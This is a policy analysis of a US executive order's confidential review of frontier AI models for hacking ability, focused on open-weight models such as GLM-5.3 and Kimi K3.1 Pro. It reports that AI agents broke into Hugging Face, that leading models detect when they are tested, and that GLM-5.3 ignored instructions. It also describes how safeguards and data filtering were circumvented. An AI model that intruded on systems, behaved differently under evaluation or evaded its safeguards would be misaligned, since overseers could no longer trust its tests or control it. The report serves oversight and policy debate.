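Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. In the largest model, token filtering hurt performance on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, compared with about a 30-fold cut for filtering whole documents. The 7,000-fold figure compares two ways of training a model from scratch, so it doesn't measure how much compute an attacker would need to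 teach the filtered model the missing knowledge. The filtered model was about ten times more robust to hostile retraining than one treated with a leading unlearning method.

Both studies used small models, but there is some evidence that filtering still works as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found that it worked better as their models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found the same in protein models with 35 million to 3 billion weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made those models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the drop was greater in the larger models.

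However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) cast doubt on how durable the protection is. The researchers rewrote the weights of two of O'Brien's models, one filtered and one unfiltered, in a mathematically equivalent form. The models gave the same answers as before but responded differently to further training. After 293 steps of retraining, the original filtered model got 58.5% of the questions it was trained on right, and the original unfiltered model got 68.9%. The rewritten filtered model reached 69.3%, so its apparent resistance had gone. Rewriting the unfiltered model could also make it look more resistant than the original filtered one. The researchers conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering once attackers can choose the form of the weights.

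That conclusion seems a bit strong for the evidence. There were only three runs of each kind, and 293 steps is far fewer than the 10,000 in O'Brien's study. On questions left out of the retraining, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, but the runs varied enough that the difference may be noise. Still, the result means that a reviewer could not rely on a developer's assurance that it had cleaned the training data. The tester would have to try retraining the model in more than one way.

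None of these filtering studies tested hacking, and there are good reasons to expect filtering to work less well there. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biology consists of specific findings, such as protocols and lab conditions, which a model learns from particular documents. Building an exploit depends much more on reading, writing and debugging code, skills that developers want to improve. GLM-5.3 seems to be an example. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu describes the model's cyber capability as "emergent" in its documentation and says that it developed faster than the company expected. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

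A hacking agent can also look up techniques as it works, the weakness O'Brien and colleagues found in their filtered models. Filtering might still remove some specialised knowledge. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's hacking score was lower as a result. But a reviewer would be unwise to treat filtered training data as proof that a model can't hack.

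### Choosing trusted partners

Under the order, the developer and the government choose together which partners get a covered model early. OpenAI's executives said they could not explain how the White House decided which customers got GPT-5.6 early, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Axios reports that the August briefings did not make clear who would qualify for early access, or whether foreign governments could.

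For an open model, the main change would probably be in what the partners receive. Until publication, the developer could let them use the model through an ordinary interface instead of giving them the weights, which a partner could leak. Partners who wanted to adapt the model for defence could retrain it on a hosted service. Thinking Machines proposes similar stages and adds that vetted safety researchers should be able to examine the weights directly.

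The best partners might also be different. The order emphasises critical infrastructure, but a bank can't fix a flaw in its operating system or browser and has to wait for whoever maintains the software. If attackers will get the model on a known date, it seems most useful to give it first to the people who write widely used software, including volunteers who maintain small but important open-source projects.

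The order requires the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry, according to the text in the Federal Register. The clearinghouse finds and confirms software flaws, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches. Partners who use an unreleased open model to find software flaws could report them to the clearinghouse. The order doesn't link the clearinghouse to the model review in this way, but it doesn't seem to prevent it.

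### What could follow a worrying result

If testers concluded that a retrained copy could build working browser exploits, officials couldn't block the release under the order, but they could share the findings with the developer and ask it to address them.

The easiest request is for more time. The developer would postpone publication while partners used the model to find flaws and software makers fixed them. The delay works best against flaws the model can find today. It helps less for organisations that install updates late or run equipment that no longer receives them.

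The developer could also open access in stages, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. Zhipu presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. Security partners tested the model in controlled settings, other users then got access through Zhipu's interface, and the weights followed on 28 August. Cornelißen notes that an announced date had passed in the meantime. Thinking Machines did something similar in July, when it previewed Inkling-Small and promised the weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

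So developers of open models will sometimes wait without any government telling them to. It is less clear what the wait achieved in Zhipu's case. Two weeks gave the partners a small head start, but any refusals Zhipu added in that time could be removed by retraining, and the released weights still contained the ability to write exploits.

Removing the model's hacking ability would be the most satisfying answer, but it is the least realistic at this stage. A developer could add refusals or try unlearning in a few weeks, but neither lasts. Filtering the training data would mean retraining the model from scratch, at close to the original cost and with uncertain results for hacking. Tse and colleagues mention newer research that gathers specific abilities into separate parts of a model during training, so the developer can leave those parts out of the published version. If this worked for hacking,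 defenders could have the full model and the public a weaker one. So far, researchers have shown it only in small models.

Finally, the developer could keep the model closed, offering it only through its own interface, and perhaps publish a smaller model instead. Thinking Machines accepts in principle that its stages need not end in open weights. Withholding them would be hard for a company whose whole business depends on openness, especially if a rival was about to publish something similar.

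Export controls, which are separate from the order, could act as a veto on release. Commerce used them against Anthropic in June, and according to WSGR Data Advisor, any model that the NSA designates as covered is a strong candidate for them. Anyone in the world can use a public download page, so if Commerce required a licence before any foreigner could receive the weights, the developer could not lawfully publish them without one. That would give officials much more influence over an American open-weight developer than the word "voluntary" suggests, and it might make some developers reluctant to ask whether their model is covered.

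### A hypothetical 30 days

Suppose an American company has finished a model and wants to publish it on day 31. The NSA has already told the company that the model is covered. Because the order sets no minimum length for the government's stage, the company and the officials agree to fit that stage and the trusted partners' stage into one month.

| Days | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The company delivers the file. Testers set it up on secure machines and record its fingerprint. | Officials described secure storage and access logs for closed models; the rest is inference |
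| 4–8 | Testers run exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges on the shipped model, then on a copy with the refusals trained out. | The order provides for cyber benchmarks; the altered copy is inference |
| 9–18 | Testers train a copy to hack better and try different software around it. | Inference, from OpenAI's 2025 study |
| 19–20 | Testers repeat the benchmarks on the retrained copy and discuss the results with the company. | The order allows sharing assessments "as appropriate" |
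| 21–30 | Trusted partners use the model through the company's interface and report flaws to software makers. | The order provides for partners; the interface is inference |
| 31 | The company publishes the weights, or chooses to wait. | The order gives officials no power to block publication |

Testers would have ample time to run the benchmarks. ExploitGym's 869 tasks, at six hours each, would take 5,214 hours in total, or a little over two days with 100 copies of the model running at once. Testing all three versions (the shipped model, the one without refusals and the one trained to hack) would take less than a week.

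The ten days for retraining are much tighter. OpenAI's researchers worked on their own company's model with its own training system, whereas government testers would be new to the model. The company's engineers could do the retraining for them, but the company would clearly benefit if the retrained model scored poorly. A sensible compromise might be for the engineers to set up the training and the testers to choose the tasks and score the results.

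Attackers also have no deadline. Someone may find a better way to train the model, or write better software around it, six months after release. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which can make the results less reliable. If a model fails to build an exploit in 30 days, that usefully shows that it isn't easy to get one from it quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that no one will get one later.

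The partners' ten days are probably the weakest part of the schedule. A strong model may find serious flaws on the first afternoon, but the software makers then have to confirm each one, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else, and their users have to install it. The 90 days in the May draft of the order looked excessive for closed models, but a period closer to that would suit an open model better.

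If the results on day 20 were bad, the company might agree to wait another month. It would be paying staff and losing sales, and a Chinese laboratory could publish an equally capable model in the second week. If it did, attackers would no longer need the American model, and most of the reason for waiting would be gone. A longer delay makes sense only while the company's model is clearly ahead of other open models.

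### Retrained copies

After publication, other people will make their own versions of the model, known as derivatives. Some will be smaller or faster, some will specialise in law or medicine, and some will never refuse a request. The order doesn't mention derivatives. Reviewing them all would not be feasible, because platforms such as Hugging Face host very large numbers of models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that these platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break platform rules, and that tests involving retraining are especially expensive to repeat at that scale.

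Officials have a practical reason to test the original model severely. If they try to turn it into a hacking tool on a generous budget, they get a fair idea of the worst that most derivatives could do, and they have to examine only one model. The estimate fails when somebody spends far more than the testers did or has better data.

A few derivatives might therefore deserve their own review. Tse and colleagues point to guidance under the European Union's AI Act, which treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the changes significantly affect its capabilities, generality or systemic risk. The American framework could adopt a similar rule and invite a new review when a derivative scores much higher than the original on an exploit benchmark. This would be particularly useful if an American company retrained a strong Chinese model, since the original would almost certainly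 not have gone through review.

Deciding what counts as a derivative could still be hard. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. Inkling is a separate model with its own weights, but it learned partly from a Chinese one. A rule based on measured ability would avoid disputes over whether one model derives from another.

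### Small laboratories

A small laboratory could rent enough computing power to train or retrain a strong model without owning a secure building or employing anyone with a security clearance. The government could keep the test copy in its own facilities, but the laboratory's copy would still be on rented machines, and a thief who took it before day 31 would end the defenders' head start. Officials could reduce that risk by offering secure storage, or by shortening the period before publication for developers who can't protect their files.

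Someone would also have to pay for the retraining. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, and a tester imitating that attacker may need to spend a similar amount, which could be a large part of the model's cost for a startup. It would be fairer for the government to provide the computing, since it wants the answer. Outside testers such as those Thinking Machines used could do some of the work, though they would not have the classified benchmark.

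A small developer would also start with less information. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework. Yet such a developer may find it hard to avoid the review. Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, expect customers, industry partners and policymakers to press the makers of highly capable models to take part. A startup that sells to banks might have to explain why the government had not reviewed its model, even though no official had told it how to get a review.

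## August to December 2026: a framework outsiders cannot read

### What the order keeps secret

The June order makes only the benchmarking in section 3(a) secret. Section 3(b), on the voluntary framework, does not mention classification. It also does not require officials to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* points out, so they could choose whether to release it.

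The White House decided not to publish the framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official conceded that it was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, quotes the remark in the *Complaint* (2026) that opened its lawsuit to get the document. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, Constantin reports. Sources told Axios that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

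If the framework were published, the developer of an open-weight model could learn how to ask whether its model was covered, what it would have to hand over and who would have access to the file. It might also learn whether a model counts as closed when the company has announced a date for publishing the weights. These details would not help an attacker much, and the developer still could not work out for itself whether its model was covered, because the threshold would remain classified.

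### The halt to CAISI's reports

Outsiders could estimate how close an open model was to the trigger if they had good public test results, but in June officials restricted one of the main sources. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

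The instruction is not public, and the Journal relied on unnamed sources. The closest thing to a first-hand document is a letter that Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, sent to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) cites the Journal's report and asks them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, so he was not attacking the order. He argued that CAISI's reports help American researchers, and that its findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's open models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

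Four weeks later CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, so the halt was not total. Nobody has explained the exception. One possible reason is that UK AISI might have published its results anyway. Another is that Kimi K3 was Chinese, so a report on it revealed no American company's secrets. The institutes did not name the American models in the comparison, which fits with officials worrying mainly about disclosing what American models could do.

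Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, thought that even the reports on Chinese models had become less complete. His 13 August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cites reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models (Khanna, 2026). Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to research these topics and publish evaluations where appropriate. Khanna also asked Lutnick to justify the reported block on CAISI's assessments.

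CAISI also lacked stable leadership. According to Khanna's letter, the administration removed Collin Burns four days after he took over in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST then took charge temporarily. In November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

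The security argument for the halt is weaker for open models than for closed ones. A foreign intelligence service could use a public report on an unreleased closed model to decide which company to break into. But once a developer has published a model's weights, attackers can test it themselves, so withholding the results mostly hurts hospitals and small companies that can't afford their own tests.

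### Who has seen the rules

Reports differ on who attended the White House briefing on 4 August. That evening, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Two days later, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. According to Stan, Semafor reported in September that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations.

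These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Axios refers to staff-level "meetings", so a source could have been in one and not known who attended another. A company smaller than Microsoft can also still be very large. Open models had some representation, since Meta and Nvidia have both released some. But both companies can wait a month to launch a model and can call the White House with questions, so their presence does little for a startup with one model to sell.

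According to Nolan, smaller developers also feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Others saw a benefit in the exemption because companies trying to catch up faced fewer obstacles. It was too early to tell who was right, and the smaller developers were worried about customers' future choices, not sales they had already lost.

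Their complaint became stronger once the White House planned to cover open models too, because developers that had been exempt would need to know the rules. A developer that expects officials to include it has to choose a launch date, promise it to customers and make sure it has enough money to last until then, without knowing how long a review takes. OpenAI and Anthropic had at least seen a draft, and both had been through something similar in June.

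### The arguments over publication

In early September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for enforceable federal rules on AI. According to Stan, they argued that keeping the framework secret strengthens the biggest laboratories' position while everyone else has to work without knowing what is in it.

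Critics had already objected in August for different reasons. ARI said a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer, who wants less regulation, saw a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work and was co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, to arrange that. They would probably disagree about what the framework should contain, but they could all object to not being able to read it.

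The government said very little in reply. Forlini could not establish whether officials were keeping quiet to protect national security, to avoid outside criticism or for some other reason. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, though. If the framework describes where the government keeps unreleased models, or which companies get them early, a foreign intelligence service would want to know. A trusted partner may be much easier to break into than OpenAI. Officials also expected to change the framework as models improved, which is easier when nobody outside has made plans based on a published text.

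Officials could address the security argument by redacting the sensitive passages and publishing the rest. Protect Democracy wants the procedure, the terms, the participants and the criteria for giving or refusing access, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. American bank regulators similarly publish the manuals their examiners use but keep their findings about particular banks confidential. Publishing participants' names is harder to justify, because a list of companies holding an unreleased hacking model is useful to an attacker even if the rules for choosing them are not. The wish for flexibility is a weaker reason for secrecy, since officials could publish a new version whenever they changed the rules.

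The complaint contrasts the government's silence with the disclosures made after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of what the AI agents had done. Protect Democracy argues that people working to prevent another such incident cannot tell whether the government's review tests for that risk, so they may duplicate or contradict the government's work.

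That argument is only partly convincing. The order classifies the benchmarking, so even a published framework might not reveal what officials test for. The complaint's better point is that independent and open-source software developers seemingly have no way to become trusted partners. If the framework does contain a way, publishing it would let maintainers of widely used software apply. Otherwise, publication would at least make the omission obvious while officials could still correct it.

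### The freedom-of-information case

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, which agencies must release unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August Protect Democracy sent requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and asked them to hurry. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records.

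Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. It argued in its complaint that several new models could pass through the review before an ordinary lawsuit ended. On the organisation's page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and that the public should not simply trust it to act in good faith.

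OSTP released the first documents, totaling 132 pages, within two weeks. Protect Democracy gave them to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote on 15 September that nearly everything was blacked out (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). He could learn little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

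On the same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report to the court. It now wanted the text of the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority behind the review. It also wanted the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under the order.

ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October and refused to release any records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. Whether the refusal broke that agreement depends on its terms. The complaint had asked for all "non-exempt" records and a list, known as a Vaughn index, justifying anything the agencies withheld, and ONCD did supply a list.

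The fullest account of the index is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny. ONCD found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page.

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
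| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. ONCD wrote in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the August statement may have been careless. But if the framework was classified on 4 August, the White House should have restricted the briefing to people with security clearances, and nothing in the coverage suggests it did.

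The government's other grounds for withholding the framework also look weak. Exemption 3 applies where another law requires or permits secrecy, and the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, so it is not obvious why it would cover rules that officials wrote themselves. Exemption 5 covers internal advice, including legal advice, and presidential communications. It fits the draft executive order well but fits a finished framework much less well, particularly one the White House has already reviewed with outside companies.

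The government has a better case for withholding the messages about trusted partners. It says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes, and Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. A customer that used a model to look for flaws in its own network might also want to keep that private.

ONCD also says it cannot separate any part of the 60 pages for release. In its August requests, Protect Democracy (2026) had asked the agencies to estimate how much of each document was exempt if they could not separate the secret parts from the rest. It is hard to believe that all seven pages of the framework are too sensitive to release, since the published order already gives the 30-day limit and the purpose of the trusted partners.

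The index does show that the framework is only seven pages long, so it may leave a lot to private negotiation. The only record the government lists on its legal authority is a draft from 24 May, three days after Trump called off the signing and more than two months before officials finished the framework. A fuller legal analysis may exist at the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue. The index also shows that officials were still telling companies about approved partners on 17 September, so they were probably using the review by then. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed. If the dispute continues, a judge can read the framework in private and decide whether the government must release some of it.

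### Where the extension stood in December

A news search on 6 December 2026 found no revised framework, no announcement that the White House had ended the exemption, and no report of a government review of an open-weight model since 12 August. The extension therefore still appeared to be only a plan almost four months after WIRED reported it.

A formal announcement would have been hard to miss, but a review could easily have gone unnoticed because the order provides for nondisclosure terms and a developer might not want customers to know that the NSA was examining its model.

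Officials could also have changed the framework without telling the public. They would only need to remove the requirement that a model be closed and tell the companies concerned. The October index is slight evidence against an early change, because it lists only the 31 July version even though the other records run to 17 September. But Protect Democracy asked specifically for the framework that officials finished by 1 August, so the agencies may not have had to list a later version.

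## October to December 2026: open models approach the trigger, most of them Chinese

While the White House kept the framework private, the open models that an extension might cover became much better at hacking. The three that matter most are Chinese. Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, and DeepSeek had released V4.1-Flash. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November.

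### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has had the most outside testing of the three. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI published an assessment on 17 September and judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The assessment was a second exception to the reported halt on CAISI's publications, and both exceptions covered Chinese models. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and rated the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That result fits the model's gain on ExploitBench.

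Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a concern for any company that lets the model act on its network, even if no attacker is involved.

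Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* examined a more ordinary kind of attack. Developers of open-source software such as Firefox often publish corrected code before users receive the update. In the meantime, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and produced working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, each costing roughly $1,000.

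The model did not have to discover an unknown flaw, the step that was difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's July test. So an open model that scores below the reported trigger can already endanger people who have not yet received the update. Lee's result also complicates giving defenders a head start. If trusted partners use an unreleased model to find flaws in open-source software, the published fixes will show attackers with older open models where to look.

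Zhipu had delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for a competitor, but anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can repeat the tests on that model. If the researchers are right, an attacker would not need to retrain the model to get past its refusals.

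GLM-5.3 is also fairly small. It has 320 billion weights, and Zhipu published them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per weight, they take up about 320 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a single server with eight large graphics chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch by publicly warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the state of the art. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says such models may reach the public faster than their American rivals.

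### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the data Moonshot removed

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. According to the launch post on its Kimi website, the company used much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for success. The tasks came from hundreds of fields.

The model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks, and removed both for the open release while keeping the ordinary coding tasks. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

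Moonshot measured the effect with its own unpublished test, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs much of the web's server code. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, with the usual defences switched on. It has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 81% of the tasks. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

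The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this would be a small obstacle for an attacker. If every flaw were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would need between four and five attempts to do as well as the version without the cuts did in three. Real flaws vary in difficulty, so a few may now be out of its reach. Someone could also train the missing skills back in, and the research on data filtering gives little reason to think this would be difficult for hacking skills.

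Still, Moonshot trained the model both with and without the security data and published both scores, which few developers have done. This is useful because other people can see roughly what the cuts achieved. On this test, the model would have been the strongest open model without the cuts, but the released version trailed V4.1-Flash.

The comparison with Kimi K3 may matter more for a government review. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 in July and found it well behind the leading American models. Three months later, extra training on the same base had raised the success rate on Moonshot's test from a third to four-fifths, even with the security data removed. K3's weights were due to be public by the end of July, so another organisation could in principle have tried the same thing. Very few have the computing power or the skill, but some governments do. A test before release can't anticipate an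 improvement of that size unless the testers also spend heavily on retraining.

### Has an open model reached GPT-5.6 level?

Moonshot's 81% is not directly comparable to the 73.5% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on ExploitBench, because the two tests are very different. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, yet it solved a third of Moonshot's test, which counts only full code execution as a success. So Moonshot's tasks must be easier for these models, perhaps because of the software or the hints.

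| Model | ExploitBench | Moonshot's exploit test | Artificial Analysis Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 73.5% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 33.3% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | – | 85.7% | 57% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 81% | 64% |

The scores in the last column, reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), come from an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than V4.1-Flash, the reverse of Moonshot's own ranking, probably because of what the index covers. Artificial Analysis (2026) designed it to help companies choose models for defence, so a model has to find flaws in source code, reproduce them and repair them without breaking the program, but it doesn't have to write a working exploit.

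One part of the index tests models on 131 memory flaws in open-source programs. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 95% on it, compared with 58% for Kimi K3, so the model got much better at finding and reproducing flaws despite Moonshot's cuts to attack data. This helps defenders, and Moonshot argues that they can use open models to check old software that rarely gets a security review. But attacks also begin with finding and reproducing flaws, so removing attack data takes away only part of what an attacker needs.

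Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro or V4.1-Flash with GPT-5.6. The best clue comes from Moonshot, which said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. GPT-5.6 Sol, public since 9 July, fits that description, but Moonshot may have meant other models. The company was under pressure from Washington and had reason to avoid looking dangerous, but it also chose to publish an 81% success rate.

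By early December, probably no open-weight model had reached GPT-5.6 level, but the margin may have been small. GLM-5.3 scored about 19 points below Sol on ExploitBench, although it had passed OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash could be closer. Testing both models on ExploitBench and The Last Ones would largely show how close they are, and any well-equipped tester could do this without asking the developers because the weights are public.

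### Why the general gap looks smaller

Open models seem closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI found in spring 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, Barry put the lag of the best open model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

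Mozilla estimated a general lag of about 4.4 months between closed and open models, based on how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can usually complete. That length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open model can handle one of about seven hours.

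Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in roughly 11 months. That seems optimistic, because the calculation uses a simplified fit to a few models, and one strong closed release could invalidate it.

A revision by Artificial Analysis in October shows how much the choice of tests matters. On the old version of the company's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55, three points behind the leader. On the new version, it scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, a gap of 12 points, although none of the models had changed (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new index relies more on private questions, which developers can't train on, and this may have hurt models that had done well on public ones.

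It also gives 15% of the weight to a set of scientific tasks. K3.1 Pro scored about 25 points below Opus 5.5 on an early version of those tasks, according to Moonshot's own figures. A gap of that size would explain nearly four of the 12 points without any cheating or overfitting.

Safeguards also affect the comparison. Mozilla notes that its general figures score Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers get them, including when a safety filter passes a request to another model. This makes the two models look slightly weaker than in UK AISI and CAISI's hacking tests, which leave the filters out. An open developer may also deliberately limit its model's hacking skills, as Moonshot did, while improving everything else.

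A short lag in general capability is therefore a poor guide to when an open model will meet a hacking trigger. Officials could still have reason to test a model that scores high on a general index, because both the index and hacking involve coding and long planning.

### The closed models move on

By December the best closed models were well ahead of GPT-5.6. UK AISI had built its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth run.

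Twelve successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be a very large change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded. According to AISI, the models found ways in that its designers had not planned. That makes the result stronger evidence about real networks than a full solve of The Last Ones, whose builders had left a route to the end. As in its earlier tests, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

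*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Irregular had found a similar jump. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In July, Irregular had seen little difference between Sol and GPT-5.5, so it does not report a jump for every new OpenAI model.

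A trigger that rose with each closed release would now be far above any open model with published results, while a fixed one would be close to the best of them. If the six-to-seven-month lag held, an open model with GPT-6 Astra's ability would arrive around spring 2027, and defenders would have until then to prepare for attackers who can use it without a filter. UK AISI's earlier warning still applies, though, since open models may take longer to catch up after a jump this big.

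### A voluntary review and Chinese developers

Nothing suggests that the review covered GLM-5.3, V4.1-Flash or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even without the exemption, taking part would have been voluntary for their developers. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that".

This seriously limits the plan because so many open models are Chinese. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 led among models with published weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was due to overtake both.

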